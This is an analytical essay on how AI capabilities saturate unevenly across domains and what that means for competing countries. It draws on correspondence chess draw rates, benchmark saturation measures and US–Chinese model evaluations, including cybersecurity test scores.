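# Uneven saturation of AI capabilities and where the remaining leads would matter

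## What it means for a capability to saturate and for a lead to be decisive

A capability saturates when making it stronger no longer changes the result. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, anyone who has learned the game can force a draw, so even the most powerful computer can't beat a careful ten-year-old. In other domains, such as drug design, greater ability keeps producing better results, and nobody knows where the limit is. As artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve, they reach the limit in some domains long before others, so the value of being ahead comes to depend on the domain.

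Uneven saturation matters to companies and states that compete over AI. In work for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz set out and criticised the case for an American race to build powerful AI. Advocates of the race hold that the first country to build it could settle whose values shape the future. Uneven saturation complicates that claim.

1. Domains have different ceilings. A ceiling is the best result possible in a domain, whatever the capability of the competitor.
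2. Where the ceiling is low, improving rivals converge on it. The domain reaches saturation: the leading competitors are near the ceiling and an observer can no longer tell their results apart.
3. Any lead that remains after that lies in the other domains, where the ceiling is high or absent.
4. A lead in one of those domains might be decisive, even over a rival who is level in all the rest.

The second step assumes that the follower keeps improving, but a country that loses its supply of chips may never reach even a low ceiling. The third step is nearly true by definition, though it leaves open the possibility that rivals catch up in every capability and no lead remains. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

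### Three causes of a ceiling

In some domains, people or machines can get close to perfect play. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay on whether AI threatens human survival, uses the word "headroom" for the space above human performance. It finds little headroom in noughts and crosses, or in solving a Rubik's cube reliably. To a lesser degree, headroom is also limited where people already get most of the available value. The essay's guess is that forks are 95% as good as they can be, so a designer of any intelligence could add only about the remaining 5%.

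In other domains, the outcome is partly random. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the best forecaster always says "heads" and is right 70% of the time in the long run, and no amount of intelligence can raise that average. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, call this "irreducible error". They also think that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting events such as elections. That separate claim is more contestable, because a domain can involve a lot of chance and still leave plenty of room between people and the best possible forecast.

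Chaos has much the same effect, even when nothing is random. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the usable forecast by about ten days, and extending it by another ten requires a further thousandfold improvement.

In other domains, progress is limited by experiments, materials or people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point early, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask what one more worker or machine adds to output, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. He compared it to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use once the planes run out. He lists five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed pace and many experiments have to be done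 in sequence. The second is that data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

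Intrinsic complexity is the problem of chaos again, and physical laws fix a best possible result, much as the rules of a game do. The other limits on Amodei's list constrain the pace of progress more than its end point, and he expects them to loosen over time. AI might devise laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. These limits would presumably loosen first for whoever has the laboratories, machines and permits, so two rivals with equally good AI could get very different amounts out of it.

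AI Impacts counts contests among the tasks with a lot of headroom, because the value of playing well depends on the opponent, who keeps reversing the other side's gains. That seems right for litigation or war, but it fails in a closed game where the defender can always force a draw. Even where it holds, both sides can keep improving indefinitely and end up no better off.

### Why the same lead can vanish or last

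A lead is how far one competitor is ahead of another, measured as a difference in score, time or outcomes. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose capability doubles every year and the follower trails by exactly one year. Catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current result, is then always one year, and the leader always has twice the follower's capability.

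Suppose that the score in some domain is 1 − 1/*c*, which approaches a ceiling of 1. When the follower has a *c* of 10 and the leader 20, they score 0.90 and 0.95. Between six and seven years later they have 1,000 and 2,000, and they score 0.999 and 0.9995. The gap has shrunk a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005. It has also become hard to see. If the score is the chance of passing a single trial, an observer who wants the gap to be twice its standard error needs about 220 trials of each competitor at the start and about 24,000 at the end. (For language-model tests, researchers have built an index of this kind of saturation.)

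If output is instead proportional to *c*, the leader produces twice as much as the follower in both years, and the absolute gap grows from 10 units to 1,000. The two cases differ only in how the domain turns capability into results.

A score near its ceiling can also hide a lead that still matters. A competitor that scores 0.9995 fails half as often as one that scores 0.999. The difference matters little on a single question, but in a project of 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, the leader finishes 61% of the time and the follower 37%. Saturation on short tasks is therefore weak evidence of saturation on long tasks made up of them.

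The number of systems at work matters too. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where at some point the ball is so nearly spherical that more polishing changes little. Noahpinion takes the idea seriously but points out that AI has a separate advantage, because people can run more copies in parallel by building more data centres. Even if each answer were as good as it could be, the supply of answers could keep growing with the hardware, so a rival with ten times the hardware would still be ahead.

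### When the scarcest input sets the total

Ten times as many answers may still be worth little if production needs something else that has not grown. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcer input limits the total. For two equally weighted inputs *A* and *B*, the constant-elasticity formula for output *Y* is

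*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to the harmonic mean, 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*). Let *A* be 100 and *B* be 1. Output is 200/101, or 1.98. Doubling the plentiful input adds about 0.5%. Doubling the scarce one brings output to 3.92, nearly twice as much. An infinite amount of *A* would lift the original 1.98 only to 2.

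The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as the same inputs show at other values:

| Elasticity | Output from 100 and 1 | Plentiful input doubled | Scarce input doubled | Limit as the plentiful input grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 (+0.5%) | 3.92 (+98%) | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.64 | 2.71 (+2.5%) | 5.08 (+92%) | 2.83 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 57.3 (+89%) | 32.6 (+8%) | none |

A bottleneck domain limits total output because its own output is scarce and the other domains need it. When the elasticity of substitution between domains is 0.5, a twofold lead in the plentiful domain raises the holder's total output by half a per cent, while a twofold lead in the bottleneck domain almost doubles it. At an elasticity of 2, no domain is a bottleneck.

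Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, apply the formula to the whole economy. Its two inputs are the output of the intelligence sector, which covers whatever people can do remotely, and the output of the physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work. If the elasticity is below 1 and the physical side stays fixed, extra intelligence eventually adds nothing. They call this "intelligence saturation". Unlike the bunching of rivals near a perfect score, it can happen when intelligence is far from any limit, because the economy is short of machines and people to do physical work.

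The existence of that limit is much more certain than its size. No one has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors, so Kording and Marinescu use a value of 0.6, taken from estimates of how capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They chose the weight on the physical sector, 0.2, for illustration. With those values, and starting from equal amounts of both inputs in the model's units, unlimited intelligence would multiply output about elevenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5 the factor is five. At 0.9, which is still below 1, it is in the millions, so output is effectively unlimited. The model also assumes that intelligence never makes the physical inputs more productive, whereas Amodei expects it to find ways around such limits over time. The disagreement over how fast AI can enlarge the physical sector is probably more important than whether the elasticity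 is just below or just above 1.

Historical evidence gives the bottleneck view some support. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American private business had automated no further tasks after 1950, while its existing machines kept improving at their actual rate, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that people still did, which the economists call "weak links", would soon have limited the gains from better machines. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms automated in which year, a measurement the economists themselves call heroic. In their simulations of the future, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone, around 2060 in the fastest scenario.

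A scarce input also makes an economy easy to damage. In the worked example at elasticity 0.5, removing half of the scarce input cuts output from 1.98 to just under 1, while removing half of the plentiful one cuts it by about 1%. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damage to a single link can cause very large losses. The leader in a bottleneck domain might gain as much by withholding its output from rivals as by producing it.

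### From a lead to a decisive advantage

None of this gives anyone power over a rival. The leader also needs conversion, which means using a lead in one domain to gain a lead in another. A lead in AI research is the obvious one to convert, since AI research could improve capabilities in all the other domains at once.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the situation, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require a much larger advantage than destruction does. A state that can wreck its rival with nuclear weapons cannot necessarily rule it, or even protect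 itself from retaliation.

How long a lead must be to prove decisive depends partly on how fast capability grows. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, reports that leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A one-year lead is a factor of two if capability doubles yearly, but a factor of about 4,000 if it doubles monthly.

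Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to that summary, doubted that any small group would get so far ahead. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a country with a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold jump to match everyone else combined. But the jump would have to cover its whole economy, and weak links make that difficult.

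Being far more capable doesn't guarantee control either. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. These cases are most relevant to a demanding standard, in which the victor imposes its values by morally acceptable means. Bostrom's definition contains no such condition, and a leader with fewer scruples might need a smaller advantage. Some readers of Grace's summary offered a counterexample, the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to those victories. The gap in technology did not settle the outcome of any of these wars by itself.

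To be decisive, a lead has to belong to someone who can use all of it. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI system together might outperform the rest of humanity and still give no one a strategic advantage, because the copies work for different owners with different aims.

What a residual lead is worth in a given domain then comes down to three questions:

1. Is there a ceiling, and how near to it are the leading competitors?
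2. How long does a lead last before the follower reaches the same result?
3. Can its holder convert it into a lead in other domains, or into power over a rival who is level there?

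## Correspondence chess, a closed game in which engines made nearly every game a draw

Correspondence chess is a case where rivals with the same tools reached a ceiling together. Players send each other moves through a server and may spend days on each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows 50 days for every ten moves in a typical event, the *5th Marian Vinchev Memorial A1 Elo 2500-2750*, plus 45 days of leave a year. Players may also consult engines, the programs that search for the best move. This would be cheating in a tournament hall, but ICCF (2026) rules require every rated event to allow computers.

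Correspondence players now have much the same computing resources. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) lists what a serious player can have at home: a powerful desktop machine, databases of millions of games, online records of how engines judge each opening, and endgame tables that give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Stockfish, the leading engine, is open-source, so a player with worse software can catch up by downloading it. Some players still own faster machines, but with an average of five days per move, even a slow one can search very deeply. Better equipment is therefore unlikely to explain why one player keeps beating another.

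### How the wins disappeared

Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with a score of +12 (twelve more wins than losses), three points ahead of the field. Later champions won with much lower scores. The results table in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows that Marjan Šemrl won with +6, and in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* Aleksandr Dronov won with only +3.

Jon Edwards, whose article describes the players' tools, won the 32nd final with two wins and no losses. He admits to "considerable fortune", since one win came from a clerical error. The other came against the player who finished last, according to the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. The chess blog Tartajubow (2025) counts 119 draws among the final's 136 games and attributes a few of the 17 decisive games to human slips, not engine errors.

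*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Dronov, the former champion, rather than from better play. The ten opponents who received a point for their game against him shared the world title. The other six players had drawn all their games, including the one with Dronov, and finished half a point behind. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that adjudicators will usually assess a dead player's unfinished games.

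The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 qualified and willing players. By 23 August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws. Tani (2026) noted this with regret in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Quick draws finish first, so the remaining games could still produce a win. But the final is not unusual. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments.

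At that rate a tournament can hardly rank its players. A player who never makes a losing mistake, and whose opponents make one in 2% of their games, has a 72% chance of winning none of the 16 games in a full-sized final. In the ICCF semi-final listed as *75yearsBdF /SF 2*, eleven players tied for first place after drawing all their games with one another, and their only wins came when opponents ran out of time. Their ratings ranged from 2286 to 2430. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the top player should have scored about 70% of the points against the bottom one.

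### Why equal players stop winning

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A move can preserve that result or make it worse for the player who moves, but it can't improve it, because the result already assumes best play. If the starting position is a draw, a player who makes no mistakes is sure of at least a draw and can win only if the opponent makes one.

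Edwards's own games show how that help disappeared. He checked his old correspondence games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. For a while, people could also win by seeing further ahead than the engines did. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. In 2017 he beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move that he had prepared before the game and that appears to lose a piece in a shallow search.

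Edwards thinks neural-network engines ended this period in about two years. In his world championship game against Sergey Osipov, he tried a plan that he hoped was still beyond them. He spent dozens of moves shuffling his pieces behind fixed pawns until Black had to advance a pawn too far. He believed he could force the next step as well, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He played a different line, and the game was drawn.

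In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards denies that the best computers simply prevailed, and credits people with the new opening ideas and long-term planning in his games. His older wins support this view better than the 32nd final does, because half of his winning margin in that final came from a clerical error.

None of these results proves that chess is a draw. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved by computer that neither side can force a win in checkers (draughts) from the starting position. Nobody has solved chess, which is a much larger game. The exact tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, while a game starts with 32. Thousands of draws between strong engines are good evidence that chess is a draw, but the results would look the same if White had a forced win too deep for any engine to find.

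A proof is also of little use to a person who can't memorise it. Sergio Scarpetta and Melikaya Nonyukela still played for a world checkers title in June 2025. *Presenting the games of the 33rd 3-Move World Championship Checkers Match* (Pask, 2025) annotates their match with the help of an engine. They played under the "3-Move" format, in which lots decide the first three moves so that players cannot keep returning to the safest openings.

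### Making room for wins again

Engines became so evenly matched that the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) now start games from openings that give one side a comfortable advantage, according to the African Chess Confederation's coverage of the event. The two engines take turns with the better side. In an ordinary opening, the weaker side can make several small errors before a draw becomes a loss. A biased opening starts the game close to that point, so a single small error can decide it. Sometimes the organisers make the advantage too large and each engine wins with the favoured side. Followers call such an opening "busted".

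Starting games from lopsided positions does reduce draws. A table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in each of the two 100-game finals that Stockfish won in 2019. The Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026, had 36. Stockfish beat Reckless, a newcomer, by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins and 23 losses. Decisive games rose from 19 to 64, but Stockfish's surplus of wins rose only to 18 because many of the additional wins offset each other. The 59% score also came from lopsided positions, so it doesn't show how often Stockfish would win from the normal start.

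Stockfish won its twelfth season title in a row, so an engine builder can hold a lead for years. That lead gives correspondence players almost no advantage over each other, because they can all use Stockfish.

Correspondence players have begun to borrow the idea. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread started by Uski (2025), members discuss an ICCF event with TCEC-style openings, and one of its participants expects 99% of the games to be decisive. The ICCF has also created a world championship in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes most opening knowledge useless. This tests players in unfamiliar positions, but their engines don't need that knowledge.

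Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposes keeping the usual starting position and changing the scoring. *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system* (Ratnaparkhi, 2024) sets out the rules. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. After a draw, the arbiter adds up the value of each side's remaining pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The side with more material gets 3 points for a "favoured draw" and the other side gets 1. If the totals are equal, both get 2. Shankland, one of the two grandmasters who tried the system in 2024, suspected that it would almost never change the winner of an event but would break ties.

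Nickel organised the first test in strong correspondence chess, a tournament of 13 players and 78 games that began on 15 November 2025. He warned that the first results would take months. The 33rd world championship final took nearly three years, so the test is probably still in progress.

Rutar's scoring makes smaller errors count, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. The new game also has a fixed result under perfect play, and Rutar says in a comment below Nickel's article that he expects his rules to increase the advantage of moving first. Suppose that perfect play gives White a favoured draw. Each of the 13 players has 12 games, half of them as White, so if they all played perfectly they would tie again on 24 points, the same total that 12 equal draws would give.

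Another ICCF tie-break rewards predicting the opponent's moves, so the ranking it produces may not reflect who plays the best chess. Under the ICCF (2025) rules for this "prediction" system, a player earns a point by correctly anticipating the opponent's reply. If the two finish level on predictions, the point goes to Black. BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), a German list of correspondence news, lists an open tournament, announced that October, that uses the system.

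### Playing a rook or a queen down

All these draws are between players who are already close to perfect play. Engines are still getting better at beating people, and the evidence comes from odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Several people outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have trained versions of that neural-network engine specifically for odds games.

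On 29 November 2025, Leela played 31 games in Jerusalem without one of its rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average international rating of 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player, and the strongest was an international master, one rank below grandmaster. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a single graphics card that handled up to 12 games at once. An extra rook is normally far more than a master needs to win, yet every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Casual online games may overstate the engine's strength, as the statistical analysis *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also cautions, but the Jerusalem organisers paid players for wins and draws and ruled out cheating.

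People do much worse in blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game. Again playing a rook down, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, then offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, winning by 20 to 14 after losing on his first day.

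Progress has been fast even when the engine starts without its queen. Leela Chess Zero's early post *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* rated the queen-odds bot at about 1800 on Lichess, the level of an ordinary club player. By December 2025, a person needed to be nearly an international master to break even with it. This comparison exaggerates the change because the first figure is for slower games than the second.

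A side that starts without a rook or a queen loses against perfect play, so Leela can score only when its opponents make mistakes, and they make fewer when they have more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the rook-odds bot is about 600 rating points weaker in long games than in blitz. Even weak players would almost certainly beat it from a rook up if they had days for each move and an engine of their own. Once both sides play almost perfectly, greater skill can't make up for a large material deficit, and the starting position decides the result, as it does in TCEC's busted openings.

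Chess is a limited guide to rivalry elsewhere because its rules give both sides the same pieces. Countries and companies start with different amounts of money, land, machinery and people. If AI brought their planning to the same near-perfect level, those differences would matter more, and the side with more resources would be less likely to lose to a cleverer opponent.

Winning a chess game also gives a player no advantage in the next one. Berliner's twelve wins gave him no extra pieces for later tournaments, whereas a company that wins a market can spend the profits on the next one. Unlike companies, chess players can't change the rules, bring in allies or cut off an opponent's supplies. Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to be under similar stress within a decade. That may be right about their jobs, but their employers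 won't necessarily end up level, even if every firm has the same software. Whether AI design has returns like those in chess is a separate dispute.

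## Language-model tests and the gap between American and Chinese models

Developers test each new language model on the same well-known, fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks. No model can score above 100%, so over time the best scores bunch together near the top. Two models that both score 97% may be equally capable, or the questions may be too easy to separate them. This uncertainty matters in the rivalry between the United States and China, because most reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up rely on test scores.

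### Measuring how saturated a test is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, but in stagnation they are still far from the test's maximum. For instance, five models that all score around 40% may share a weakness that a new kind of model will overcome, spreading the scores out again.

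Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. For a test of *n* questions,

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

If the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%, the standard error is 0.062 (using the square root of 1,000, about 32), *R* is 0.48 and the index is 0.79. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. If the scores were 60% and 40%, *R* would be 1.62 and the index would be 0.07.

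Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, whereas the usual formula for a standard error divides by *n*. They chose the square root so that a few tests with hundreds of thousands of questions would not distort the comparison, but this treats 1,000 questions as if there were only 32. With the usual formula, the three-point gap in the example is 2.7 standard errors wide and the index falls below 0.001. When they applied the usual formula to real tests, the order of the tests hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of the index's five bands. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

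The index alone also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Scores of 42% and 40% on the same 1,000 questions give an index of 0.97, although the best model fails more than half of them. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the highest achievable score, which is rarely known and may be below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of 60 widely used text-based tests, including 14 where it was at least 0.9. A test's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated tests rises from 43% among those up to two years old to 55% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age still matters in a regression that includes the tests' other properties. Tests with more questions are less saturated, partly because a larger *n* reduces the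 standard error used in the formula.

Tests written by experts also kept separating models for longer than other tests of a similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 tests were private. Tests with open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests.

### What a high score leaves out

A score records whether an answer was right, but not how the model reached it. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several other institutions examined this process in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They recreated saturation with models whose abilities they could check. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and collected every question that all three had answered correctly. These easy questions stood in for a saturated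 test.

The researchers estimated each new model's true ability from the harder questions, using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that works out the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A language model then judged only correct solutions to the easy questions, comparing the new model's solutions in pairs with those of older models. The researchers predicted the new model's ability from these comparisons. Because every solution was correct, scores could not distinguish the models, and the best available guess without the judge was the average ability of the older models.

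Across 16 new models, the judge's comparisons cut the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26. The size of the improvement depended on the domain:

| Domain | Error using scores alone | Error using the judge's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

Only the improvements in coding and cybersecurity were statistically significant. In these domains a model works through many steps with software tools, so two correct solutions can differ in how directly each model reached them. When the researchers hid the tool use from the judge, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but barely changed in coding. Hiding the model's reasoning made the predictions worse in both domains.

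The method failed in early 2025, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the judge badly underestimated the five reasoning models, so their average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other models. This is a problem for anyone tracking a rival, because a sudden lead is most likely to come from a new kind of model.

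Accuracy scores also don't show how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate gives 236 false answers and the one with a 4% rate gives 16. Their accuracy is the same, but a user who can't check the answers would much prefer the second model. All four models are American. A developer can probably train a model to decline more often, so this kind of lead may not last long.

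### Three per cent or eight months

The best-known figures for the gap between American and Chinese models come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It compares each country's best score on LiveBench, a public ranking that grades models on questions, puzzles and tasks. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months.

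By October the American lead was about 3%. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for V4.1 Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world. If the scores are out of 100, it missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's model missed 16.6, so the Chinese model missed about 14% more. Both models still had plenty of room to improve, so the limit of a maximum score can't explain all of the convergence.

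Stanford University's AI Index had put the countries almost level months earlier. It found a gap of only 2.7% in March and described it as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Two months later, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was at least three times as large. Neither figure is wrong, but they come from different measures, and joining them into one series would wrongly suggest that the gap had opened and closed again.

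The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison, and is narrowest just after a Chinese release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

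Estimates of the gap in time vary even more widely. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had reported a gap of eight months.

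### Where the gap is widest

That estimate comes from the center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). On DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the American government, a rival of China's, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The results differed mainly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

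CAISI also combines its test results into a single ability score. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of a few per cent, even allowing for the better model DeepSeek has released since.

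The results behind the combined score vary widely. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with the best of three American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 97.8% | 98.7% |
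| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| CTF-Archive | Computer security puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% |
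| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |

The models are level in competition mathematics, within the margin of error. All four score at least 95% on these school-level problems, so the result is not evidence of parity in mathematical research. The gap on PortBench is more than seven standard errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind in abstract reasoning, scoring 46% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzle set against 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had already found in its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, that the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

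One possible explanation is that Chinese developers train towards the public tests. The two software tests fit this explanation, since GLM-5.2 trails by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 38 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. But GLM-5.2 also does poorly on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are both public. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as secrecy, because the widest gaps are on tasks that take many steps with software tools and that no model has yet mastered. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

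Measured in time, the American lead is shorter in cybersecurity than it is overall. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, the model matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall, but in cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. The gap in cybersecurity scores was still very large because the best American models had just improved sharply. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which arrived in April, among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. A model four months behind can therefore score far below the leader or almost level with it, depending on how much the leader improved in those months.

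Chinese developers narrowed the gap over the summer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same round of testing. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was starkest at the last stage of an attack, when the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

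GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks without human help, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) cites their finding and concludes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

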